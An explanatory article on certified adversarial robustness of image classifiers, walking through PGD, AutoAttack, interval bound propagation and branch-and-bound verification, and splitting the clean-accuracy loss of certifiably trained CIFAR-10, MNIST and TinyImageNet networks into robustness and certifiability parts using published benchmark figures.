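# How much accuracy do certified classifiers lose to robustness, and how much to the need for a proof?

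## What is the difference between a robust classifier and a certified one?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that it labels correctly. Even when clean accuracy is high, changing a picture's colour values too slightly for a person to notice can often make the network give a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and researchers have studied this weakness since about 2013. A classifier is robust on a picture if it keeps the right label under every change up to a stated size. It is certified on that picture if there is also a mathematical proof that it is robust there, usually computed by a program called a verifier.

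Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that networks trained to be certifiable label ordinary pictures much less accurately than conventional ones. To see where this loss might come from, we need to know what role robustness and proof each play in training.

Proving that a classifier is robust is a modest goal. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. But the claim that a small change to a given picture leaves its label unchanged is precise enough to prove or refute.

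### The perturbation ball

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test pictures. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 values from 0 to 255. The radius, ε, is the largest change to each value that the classifier must withstand. At ε = 8/255, all the values may change at once, each independently by up to 8, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. At ε = 2/255, it stays between 118 and 122.

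The pictures within the radius form the perturbation ball. Its shape depends on how one measures the size of a change. The measure here is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and under it the "ball" is really a box with 3,072 dimensions. A network f gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. It is robust at a picture x with correct label y if

f(x′) gives y the highest score for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

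True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which this holds. Checking every case is infeasible because, even counting only whole brightness steps, a ball of radius 8/255 can contain 17 to the power of 3,072 pictures, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

### Estimating the worst case from below

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the robust version of this as a min-max problem:

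min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss on any picture in the ball, and the outer minimum is over the weights, which are chosen to keep that loss low. If we could compute the inner maximum exactly and bring it close to zero, no allowed change to the training pictures would fool the network. But the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, and no known method finds the highest one fast enough to be used in training.

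Adversarial training settles for a high peak. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball and repeats one step:

x_new = clip( x_old + α · sign(gradient of L at x_old) )

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value slightly to raise the loss. Each step moves every value by α in that direction, and clipping brings back any value that has left the ball. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 brightness levels, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels each. They then trained the network on the resulting picture instead of the original.

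The loss PGD finds is at most the true maximum, so adversarial training works with an underestimate. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures and found that the final losses lay close together, without outliers. They took this as evidence that much higher peaks are hard to find with gradients, but granted that isolated ones might still exist. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights with the gradient at the worst picture, but it requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds here. The case for the update is therefore also empirical, based on the fact that the training loss goes down.

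The same uncertainty arises when testing a finished network. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. The second drop came only from a stronger attack on the same network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives a clearer example of an attack failing. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to make a small network misread a handwritten "eight", but an exhaustive search found a picture in the same ball that the network read as a "two".

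Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many such failures to the use of a fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns almost all probability to the correct label, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions, so a defence can look strong merely because its gradients have vanished.

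AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. On 49 published networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%. Attacked accuracy, the share of test pictures still labelled correctly after a strong attack within the radius, can therefore overstate a network's robustness if the attack misses changes that would alter the label.

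### Bounding the worst case from above

Certified training replaces the inner maximum with a guaranteed upper bound. The method that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates lower and upper limits for every value in the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

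Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, illustrate IBP with a toy network that has two inputs and one output:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1.

A ReLU is the standard switch inside such networks: it passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose that y is the lead of the correct label over its only rival, so that the network is safe as long as y never falls below 0. The calculation takes three lines:

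- x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 1 = 2.
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂) therefore lies between 0 and 2.
- y therefore lies between 2 − 2 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2.

That proves the limits for infinitely many inputs at once, and here the limits are also exact, since y reaches both 0 (at x₁ = x₂ = 1) and 2.

The proof fails if we add one more ReLU, as in y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). Each ReLU on its own ranges from 0 to 2, so IBP can only place y between −2 and 2. The true range is still 0 to 2, because x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ can't both be positive, so at least one ReLU is always zero. IBP misses this because it bounds each value separately and ignores how the values depend on each other. In a real network, the resulting error accumulates from layer to layer, and the bounds can become far too wide to be useful.

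To turn the limits into a training loss, one gives the correct class the lowest score they allow and every other class the highest, then computes the loss on those scores. This combination may not come from any picture in the ball, but its loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, and if the correct class still has the highest score, the picture is certified. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained this way adapts to the method, and its limits start out very loose and tighten during training. Many later methods mix this loss with an attack-based one and leave the proof to a verifier that runs after training.

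### What a verifier can and cannot prove

A verifier is sound if it never declares a picture robust when an adversarial example exists in the ball. Every verifier that issues certificates must be sound. A complete verifier, given enough time, also always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a robust picture is robust, as IBP does on the second toy network. Other methods based on convex relaxation, which replace the network's exact behaviour on the ball with a larger convex set that is easier to compute with, may fail in the same way.

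The standard way to make a verifier complete is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases until the bounds settle each one. In the second toy network, one split is enough. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, the second ReLU is off and y = 2 − (x₁ + x₂). If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU is off and y = 2 + (x₁ + x₂). In both cases y is at least 0, so the network is safe.

The difficulty is the number of cases. A ReLU that can be either on or off for inputs within the radius is called an unstable neuron. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the problem is linear, and standard linear programming solves it quickly. But n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and the smallest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 8,300 ReLUs.

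Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the case-by-case search? Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a strong reason to doubt it. They showed how to build any instance of 3-SAT, a famously hard logic puzzle, into a ReLU network. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold, and the task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all clauses together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU handles a clause:

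c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one of the q's is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. To negate a statement, the network computes 1 − q. A final neuron adds up the results, and its value can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Inputs to a network may be fractions, so Katz and colleagues add further ReLUs that force each input close to 0 or 1. A fast, exact method for deciding what outputs a ReLU network can produce would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Deciding whether any input violates a property is NP-complete. Robustness is the claim that no such input exists, so *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) classes several robustness problems for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete.

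These results concern the worst case. Many real instances are much easier, though how much easier depends on the network. In practice, a complete verifier runs with a time limit, and a picture it has not settled by then does not count as certified. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per picture, then tried a relaxation that needs less computation. If that failed too, they counted the picture as attackable.

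### Four accuracies in order

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves the correct label throughout the radius. For one network, one test set and one radius, it stands in a fixed order with the other three measures:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

A sound proof covers only pictures that are truly robust, and a truly robust picture survives every attack. The ball around a picture includes the unmodified picture itself, so a picture that the classifier mislabels before any change counts as a failure on all four measures.

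Only true robust accuracy can't be measured directly, but certified accuracy bounds it from below and accuracy under attack bounds it from above. A picture without a certificate may have an adversarial example, or the verifier may have been too weak or too slow to prove that it has none. On one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Gowal and colleagues could certify 44.1% of test pictures with IBP alone and 50.0% with a complete verifier under a time limit, so IBP alone understated the network's robust accuracy by at least 5.9 points. A picture that survives an attack may be robust, or it may fall to another attack. The gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is definitely due to a lack of robustness, because the attack found an adversarial example for each picture in it. But the gap doesn't show whether some other classifier could have resisted the attack without giving up clean accuracy.

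Attacked accuracy and certified accuracy are sometimes close. Croce and Hein tested a certifiably trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its clean accuracy was 98.38%, its attacked accuracy 93.96% and its certified accuracy 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. For an adversarially trained network, the gap can be almost as large as possible. Mao and colleagues measured an attacked accuracy of 72.41% for one such network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test pictures within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on most of the 72% of pictures it classified correctly under attack, but nobody has proved it.

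Separating the clean accuracy lost to robustness from that lost to the need for a proof requires comparing three kinds of network. A standard network is trained to minimise the loss on unmodified pictures. An adversarially trained network is trained to minimise the loss on pictures modified by PGD or a similar attack, and is robust as far as anyone can tell, but has no proof of robustness. A certifiably trained network is trained to minimise a loss that involves computed bounds, and a verifier can afterwards certify a good part of the pictures on which it is robust. All three can have the same layers and learn from the same pictures, so that only the training method differs.

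## How is the accuracy loss split in two, and what are the figures?

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the standard network that Mao and colleagues use as a reference labels 91.27% of clean test pictures correctly, and their best certifiably trained network labels 78.82%. The difference is 12.45 percentage points. An adversarially trained network with the same layers reaches 88.67%, and this middle value divides the loss in two:

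91.27 − 78.82 = (91.27 − 88.67) + (88.67 − 78.82)

12.45 = 2.60 + 9.85

The 2.60 points are the robustness part, the clean accuracy lost between a standard network and one trained to resist attacks. The 9.85 points are the certifiability part, the further loss between that network and one trained so that a verifier can prove its robustness. With A for clean accuracy, the general form is

A(standard) − A(certifiable) = [A(standard) − A(adversarial)] + [A(adversarial) − A(certifiable)]

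The two parts always add up to the whole loss because A(adversarial) is subtracted in one and added in the other, so it cancels out. The adversarially trained network belongs in the middle because a network can be robust without a proof, but can't be proved robust without being robust. The demand for robustness therefore has to be added first and the demand for a proof second.

Either part of the loss can be negative. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, EDAC, a newer adversarial training method, gave a clean accuracy of 99.58%, slightly above the standard network's 99.50%. With the EDAC network as the middle step of the comparison, the robustness part would be −0.08 points.

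### The set-up of the benchmark

All the networks in the benchmark use the CNN7 architecture, which has seven layers and more than ten million adjustable parameters. Most of the layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues use TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Having so many classes makes the task much harder, and even the standard network labels only 47.96% of the test pictures correctly.

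Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = (1 − w) · L_clean + w · L_robust + L_reg

L_clean is the loss on the unmodified picture. L_reg stabilises training and discourages large weights. L_robust differs between methods, and w determines how much it counts. For the adversarially trained networks, w is 1 and L_robust is the loss on a picture found by PGD. On CIFAR-10, PGD takes eight steps at 2/255 and ten at 8/255, with three starting points in both cases.

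The certifiably trained networks in the split above and in the table below come from MTL-IBP, a method from 2024 that mixes the attack loss with the loss from interval bounds:

L_robust = (1 − τ) · L_PGD + τ · L_IBP

Setting τ to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives training with interval bounds alone. Mao and colleagues tried a few values of τ for each dataset and radius. For CIFAR-10, the best was 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255. At the smaller radius, w was 0.9, so the interval loss had a weight of 0.009 in the total, against 0.891 for the attack loss and 0.1 for the clean loss. These weights don't measure each term's influence, since the interval loss can be far larger than the other two.

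The two networks at 2/255 differ in more than the interval term. The adversarially trained one had no clean loss in its objective. MTL-IBP training used attacks over twice the radius, up to 4/255, and a different random initialization, designed to keep the interval bounds from growing too fast from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues also tuned the penalty on large weights separately for each method.

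After training, they tried to certify each test picture with IBP, then with CROWN-IBP, which adds a tighter relaxation for the network's output, and finally with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. The time limit was 1,000 seconds per picture.

### The loss in clean accuracy

Mao and colleagues report the accuracies in the first three columns of numbers. The last two columns are differences calculated from their figures and do not appear in their paper. All accuracies are percentages.

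| Data and radius | Standard | Adversarially trained (PGD) | Certifiably trained (MTL-IBP) | Robustness part | Certifiability part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 99.18 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.74 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 78.82 | 2.60 | 9.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 54.28 | 12.56 | 24.43 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 35.97 | 1.18 | 10.81 |

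The certifiability part is larger in every row. It makes up about two thirds of the loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about four fifths on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and about nine tenths on TinyImageNet. Robustness accounts for a larger share of the CIFAR-10 loss at the larger radius, because going from 2/255 to 8/255 multiplies the robustness part by almost five and the certifiability part by 2.5.

Percentage points can understate how much worse a network has become. On TinyImageNet, the total loss is 11.99 points, slightly less than on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but it is a quarter of the standard network's accuracy. On MNIST, both parts of the loss are below one point because errors are so rare to begin with. The standard network misreads 50 of 10,000 digits. At a radius of 0.3, the adversarially trained network misreads 57 and the certifiably trained one 126, more than twice as many as either of the others.

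Some of the smallest differences may be due to chance. A robustness part of 0.03 points on MNIST amounts to three test images. Mao and colleagues trained each certifiable network three times from different random starts, and for MTL-IBP the standard deviation of clean accuracy ranged from 0.02 points on MNIST at radius 0.3 to 0.49 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Using the three-run average for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 53.72%, would raise the certifiability part from 24.43 to 24.99 points. They don't report repeated runs for the standard and adversarially trained networks, but both parts on CIFAR-10 and the certifiability part on TinyImageNet are many times larger than this variation. In the MNIST row for 0.1, both the adversarially trained and the certifiably trained network were trained at a radius of 0.2, twice the test radius.

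An earlier comparison supports the small figures for MNIST, but only for some methods. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) reports an error of 0.8% on clean digits for adversarial training at a radius of 0.3. Three methods that use interval bounds had errors of 1.5% to 2.1%, so their certifiability part is 0.7 to 1.3 points. COAP, an older method that trains on a different convex relaxation, had an error of 11.0%, so its certifiability part is 10.2 points. At a radius of 0.4, COAP's error was 73.7%, while the interval methods' errors were 2.4% to 3.3%. The loss can therefore be large even on an easy dataset if the training method does not suit the radius.

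### The choice of certified training method

Only the certifiability part of the loss depends on which certifiable network one picks. Mao and colleagues tuned six certified training methods for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CROWN-IBP is both a verifier and a training method that uses the same bounds. SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box around a picture found by an attack. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first layers and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box. In the last column, the middle value is again the adversarially trained network's 88.67%.

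| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certifiability part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 21.18 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 21.07 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 14.23 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 11.62 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 10.81 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 9.85 |

With plain IBP, the certifiability part is more than twice as large as with MTL-IBP. The IBP network loses 11.33 more points of clean accuracy, yet it has the lowest certified accuracy of the six. Provable robustness therefore does not require a certifiability part of 21 points for CNN7 at this radius. The same happens on a smaller scale at 8/255, where IBP and MTL-IBP certify almost the same share of pictures (35.28% and 35.41%) but have certifiability parts of 30.20 and 24.43 points.

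The figures vary even within one method, because SABR and MTL-IBP both have a setting that controls how much the interval bounds count. When Mao and colleagues lowered it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose at first, but then certified accuracy fell sharply while clean accuracy kept rising. Kaulen and colleagues point out that either method can be tuned until it is just adversarial training. The certifiability part is then close to zero, but a verifier can prove almost nothing, so the certifiability part means little without the corresponding certified accuracy.

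Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. Kaulen and colleagues used the same architecture but searched for good combinations of both. One of their SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. Measured against the 88.67% clean accuracy from the benchmark, its certifiability part is 6.71 points instead of 9.85, while its certified accuracy is 0.3 points lower. On TinyImageNet, another SABR network reaches 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy, which reduces the certifiability part from 10.81 to 4.68 points with about the same drop in certified accuracy.

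These two subtractions compare networks trained with different code and tuning, because Kaulen and colleagues did not train their own adversarial baseline. Like Mao and colleagues, they also chose their settings on the test images, which makes the results look better than they should. Still, the benchmark's figures probably overstate how much accuracy a network must lose to be certifiable. Gains from newer methods also suggest this, including gains from distillation, in which a certifiable network learns from an adversarially trained one (for example, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026)).

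### Measured parts and unavoidable costs

It is tempting to read the robustness part as the price of robustness and the certifiability part as the price of proof. To see what is wrong with this, imagine that we could search through every possible setting of CNN7's weights, and fix a share of pictures, r, that we want certified. Let S be the highest clean accuracy of any setting at all, R the highest among settings that are truly robust on at least a share r of pictures, and C the highest among settings for which the verifier can prove robustness on at least that share. Every setting that qualifies for C also qualifies for R, so

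C ≤ R ≤ S

The unavoidable cost of robustness for this architecture is S − R, and the unavoidable additional cost of proof is R − C. Neither can be negative. But training does not find the best weights. Suppose that the standard network falls short of S by s points, the adversarially trained one short of R by a points, and the certifiable one short of C by c points. Then

robustness part = (S − R) + (a − s)

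certifiability part = (R − C) + (c − a)

Nobody knows S, R or C, or any of the three shortfalls. The 9.85 points at 2/255 could come mostly from R − C or mostly from c, and better training could help a great deal only in the second case. The improvements from IBP to MTL-IBP, and then to the retuned SABR network, show that c was large for the earlier methods, but not how much of it remains.

The shortfall a appears in both lines with opposite signs. If adversarial training became one point worse on clean pictures, the robustness part would grow by one point and the certifiability part would shrink by one, even though the certifiable network had not changed. A poor adversarial baseline therefore overstates the accuracy lost to robustness and understates the accuracy lost to the need for a proof.

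The formulas also assume that the adversarially trained network is robust on a share r of the pictures. With r set to the certifiable network's certified accuracy, this is plausible at 2/255, where r is 64.41% and the adversarially trained network withstands attacks on 72.41% of pictures. At 8/255, r is 35.41% and the adversarially trained network withstands attacks on 35.93%, so a slightly stronger attack could show that the assumption is false.

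The split also doesn't show what causes each part of the loss. The adversarially trained and certifiable networks at 2/255 differ in their starting weights, their attack radius, how much weight training gives to clean pictures, and the interval term, and the 9.85 points combine the effects of all four. Separating them would take experiments that change one setting at a time, or evidence from inside the networks, some of which Mao and colleagues collected.

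### The loss in robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is only half of the comparison, because a certifiable network may also be less robust than an adversarially trained one. The same kind of subtraction works here. It starts from the attacked accuracy of the adversarially trained network and ends at the certified accuracy of the certifiable network, with the certifiable network's own attacked accuracy in the middle. At 2/255 the three figures are 72.41%, 67.69% and 64.41%:

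72.41 − 64.41 = (72.41 − 67.69) + (67.69 − 64.41)

8.00 = 4.72 + 3.28

The certifiable network's attacked accuracy is 4.72 points lower than the other network's. The 3.28 points are the verification gap, which is the share of pictures on which no attack succeeded against the certifiable network but it could not be proved robust. The other rows are calculated in the same way from the benchmark's figures for PGD and MTL-IBP.

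| Data and radius | Attacked, adversarially trained | Attacked, certifiably trained | Certified, certifiably trained | Loss in attacked accuracy | Verification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.44 | 98.37 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 94.55 | 93.90 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 4.72 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93 | 36.02 | 35.41 | −0.09 | 0.61 |
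| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 28.49 | 27.73 | 4.67 | 0.76 |

On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the loss in attacked accuracy is less than half the certifiability part. It is the larger of the two only on MNIST at 0.1, at 0.53 points against 0.29. In two rows, the certifiable network does slightly better under attack. The two losses differ most on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the certifiable network's clean accuracy is 24.43 points lower than the adversarially trained network's, but their accuracy under attack is about the same. Most of the extra pictures that the adversarially trained network gets right are therefore ones that an attack can make it get wrong.

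The verification gap depends on the verifier as well as on the network. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, interval bounds alone certify 0.62% of pictures, CROWN-IBP certifies 23.31%, and branch and bound certifies 64.41%. The gap is 3.28 points with branch and bound, but would have been 67 points with interval bounds alone. Swapping one strong verifier for another makes hardly any difference. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and found only 15 pictures out of 10,000 that one could certify and the other could not. Both work on the same principle, so they may fail on the same pictures for the same reason.

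The loss in attacked accuracy is harder to interpret because it is the difference between two upper estimates. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and a combination of PGD and a branch-and-bound search on the certifiable ones, and judged the two attacks to be about equally strong. At 2/255, the certifiable network's true robust accuracy is between 64.41% and 67.69%. The adversarially trained network's true advantage is at most 8.00 points, and it may have none, because there is no useful lower limit on its robust accuracy.

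The result also depends on which adversarially trained network is the baseline. At 8/255, the EDAC network has nearly the same clean accuracy as the PGD network (78.95% against 78.71%) but a higher attacked accuracy, 42.48%. The loss in attacked accuracy is therefore 6.46 points with EDAC as the baseline, instead of −0.09 with PGD.

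## What must be held equal for the comparison to be fair?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the split was 12.56 points of lost clean accuracy for robustness and 24.43 for the need for a proof. The robust networks behind these figures were all small and were all tested at the same radius, but they could still differ in training schedule, in the robustness they achieved and in how much clean accuracy their training traded for certificates. Each of these factors, including network size, can change the figures by several points.

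Even the radius is equal only at test time. Kaulen and colleagues allowed training radii of up to twice the test radius. Their SABR network for a test radius of 2/255, which has 81.96% clean accuracy, was trained at a radius of about 3.1/255.

### The adversarial baseline

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists four adversarially trained CNN7 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two from PGD and two from EDAC. For each method, one network trained for 240 epochs (passes through the training pictures). The other trained for 30, with a different optimiser and a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero. The table shows how the accuracy loss splits with each network as the middle step. The standard network (91.27%) and the MTL-IBP network (54.28%) stay the same, so the total loss is always 36.99 points. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

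| Adversarial baseline | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Robustness part | Certifiability part | Certifiability share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71 | 35.93 | 12.56 | 24.43 | 66% |
| PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14 | 42.55 | 15.13 | 21.86 | 59% |
| EDAC, 240 epochs | 78.95 | 42.48 | 12.32 | 24.67 | 67% |
| EDAC, 30 epochs | 73.55 | 41.99 | 17.72 | 19.27 | 52% |

The certifiability share ranges from 52% to 67%, although the certifiable network is the same in every row.

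The 52% comes from a poor baseline. The EDAC network trained for 30 epochs is less accurate than the one trained for 240, both on clean images and under attack, so it lost more clean accuracy without becoming more robust. The paper includes it because it was the best teacher for a certifiable network, by about a quarter of a point in certified accuracy.

Choosing between the two PGD networks is harder, because the one trained for 240 epochs has 2.57 points more clean accuracy but 6.62 points less attacked accuracy. The EDAC network trained for 240 epochs largely avoids this trade-off. It has the highest clean accuracy of the four, and its attacked accuracy is within 0.07 points of the best. With this baseline, the certifiability share is 67%, almost the same as in the original split. The agreement is partly luck, because the original PGD network happens to have nearly the same clean accuracy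 as the EDAC network despite being much less robust.

At 2/255, Mao and colleagues again found EDAC slightly better than PGD, with a clean accuracy of 89.18% compared with 88.67% and almost identical attacked accuracy. Using EDAC instead of PGD lowers the loss attributed to robustness from 2.60 to 2.09 points and raises the loss attributed to the need for a proof from 9.85 to 10.36 points. The certifiability share therefore rises from 79% to 83%.

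### Equal radius or equal robustness

Two networks attacked at the same radius can differ in how many pictures they still classify correctly. An alternative is to compare the clean accuracy of networks with the same attacked accuracy. At 8/255, the original PGD network and the MTL-IBP network have nearly the same attacked accuracy, so a difference in measured robustness can't explain the 24.43-point loss attributed to certifiability.

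The EDAC network strengthens this argument. Its attacked accuracy is 6.46 points above the MTL-IBP network's 36.02%, and its clean accuracy is 78.95%. The highest clean accuracy among adversarially trained CNN7s with at least 36.02% attacked accuracy is therefore at least 78.95%. The MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is 54.28%, so the certifiability part at equal attacked accuracy is at least 78.95 − 54.28 = 24.67 points.

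It could be larger. Adversarial training over a smaller radius usually reduces clean accuracy less, and the PGD network trained for 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 88.67%. A network trained at an intermediate radius might keep an attacked accuracy of 36% at 8/255 and label more than 79% of clean pictures correctly. Finding out would require training adversarial networks at several radii and testing them all at 8/255.

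The same reasoning applies at 2/255, where the MTL-IBP network has an attacked accuracy of 67.69% and the EDAC network 72.42%. If the two were matched on attacked accuracy, the certifiability part would be at least 10.36 points, since the EDAC network may have lost some clean accuracy in gaining robustness that the MTL-IBP network lacks.

One weakness of such matches is that Mao and colleagues attacked the two kinds of network with different methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* removes most of this doubt at 8/255 by reporting AutoAttack results for three MTL-IBP networks trained from different random starts. They average 35.42% accuracy under attack and 53.54% clean accuracy. The PGD network's 35.93% was also measured with AutoAttack. When both kinds of network face the same attack, their attacked accuracies still differ by only about half a point, while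 their clean accuracies differ by about 25 points.

A stronger attack could still leave the PGD and MTL-IBP networks with different attacked accuracies. The EDAC network's attacked accuracy could drop by more than six points before it fell below the MTL-IBP network's, which is another reason to prefer the EDAC network as the baseline.

### The point on the trade-off curve

Changing the settings of a certified training method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues compared methods by their Pareto fronts instead of by single networks. A network is on the front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

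To find the fronts, they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results from the networks trained so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. They searched over settings such as the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training and attack radii and the weight of the interval bounds. They ran the search three times for each method and radius, with 100 trials each time, so every method was given the same number of networks, 300 per radius.

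Running a complete verifier on all 300 networks would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues estimated certified accuracy during the search with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, which are fast but incomplete. They then ran the complete branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, on networks from the resulting front. At 8/255, the fast and complete verifiers gave nearly the same ranking of these networks. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so the search may have missed some good networks.

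The next table shows the two ends of each front on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The certifiability parts use the original PGD network's 78.71% as their baseline. Using the EDAC network instead would add 0.24 points to each.

| Method | Clean / certified, high-clean end | Certifiability part | Clean / certified, high-certified end | Certifiability part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 16.51 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 27.73 |
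| CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 17.28 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 28.98 |
| SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 19.59 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 23.78 |
| MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 19.89 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 26.84 |

For plain IBP, the clean accuracy lost to the need for a proof can be 16.51 or 27.73 points with the same architecture, data and radius, depending on which trained network is chosen. The network with the smaller loss has 11.22 points more clean accuracy but 7.02 points less certified accuracy. The fronts, which show the best trade-offs found between the two accuracies, could extend further, because Kaulen and colleagues set the search to avoid networks with less than 25% certified or 40% clean accuracy at this radius.

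Which method looks best also depends on the certified accuracy at which the methods are compared. At about 28.5%, IBP, the oldest of the four, has 3 points more clean accuracy than SABR. Near 35%, SABR and MTL-IBP have more clean accuracy than IBP, but their lead is smaller than in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, where MTL-IBP led by 5.77 points at nearly the same certified accuracy. After the new search, an MTL-IBP network leads an IBP network by 3.20 points, with 54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy against 50.98% and 35.35%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled since the first IBP methods.

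At 2/255, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy worsens abruptly along SABR's front. Moving from the network with 79.90% clean accuracy to the one with 81.96% lowers certified accuracy by 0.38 points. Gaining another 1.14 points of clean accuracy, to reach 83.10%, lowers it by a further 4.08. This last step reduces the certifiability part from 6.71 to 5.57 points, but most users who care about certificates would probably not take it.

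### Tuning, code and luck

The search treated all methods alike, so it also showed how poorly some had been tuned before. CROWN-IBP gained the most at 2/255. The benchmark's CROWN-IBP network had 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy, while one of the new ones has 76.33% and 60.94%. The certifiability part fell from 21.07 points to 12.34.

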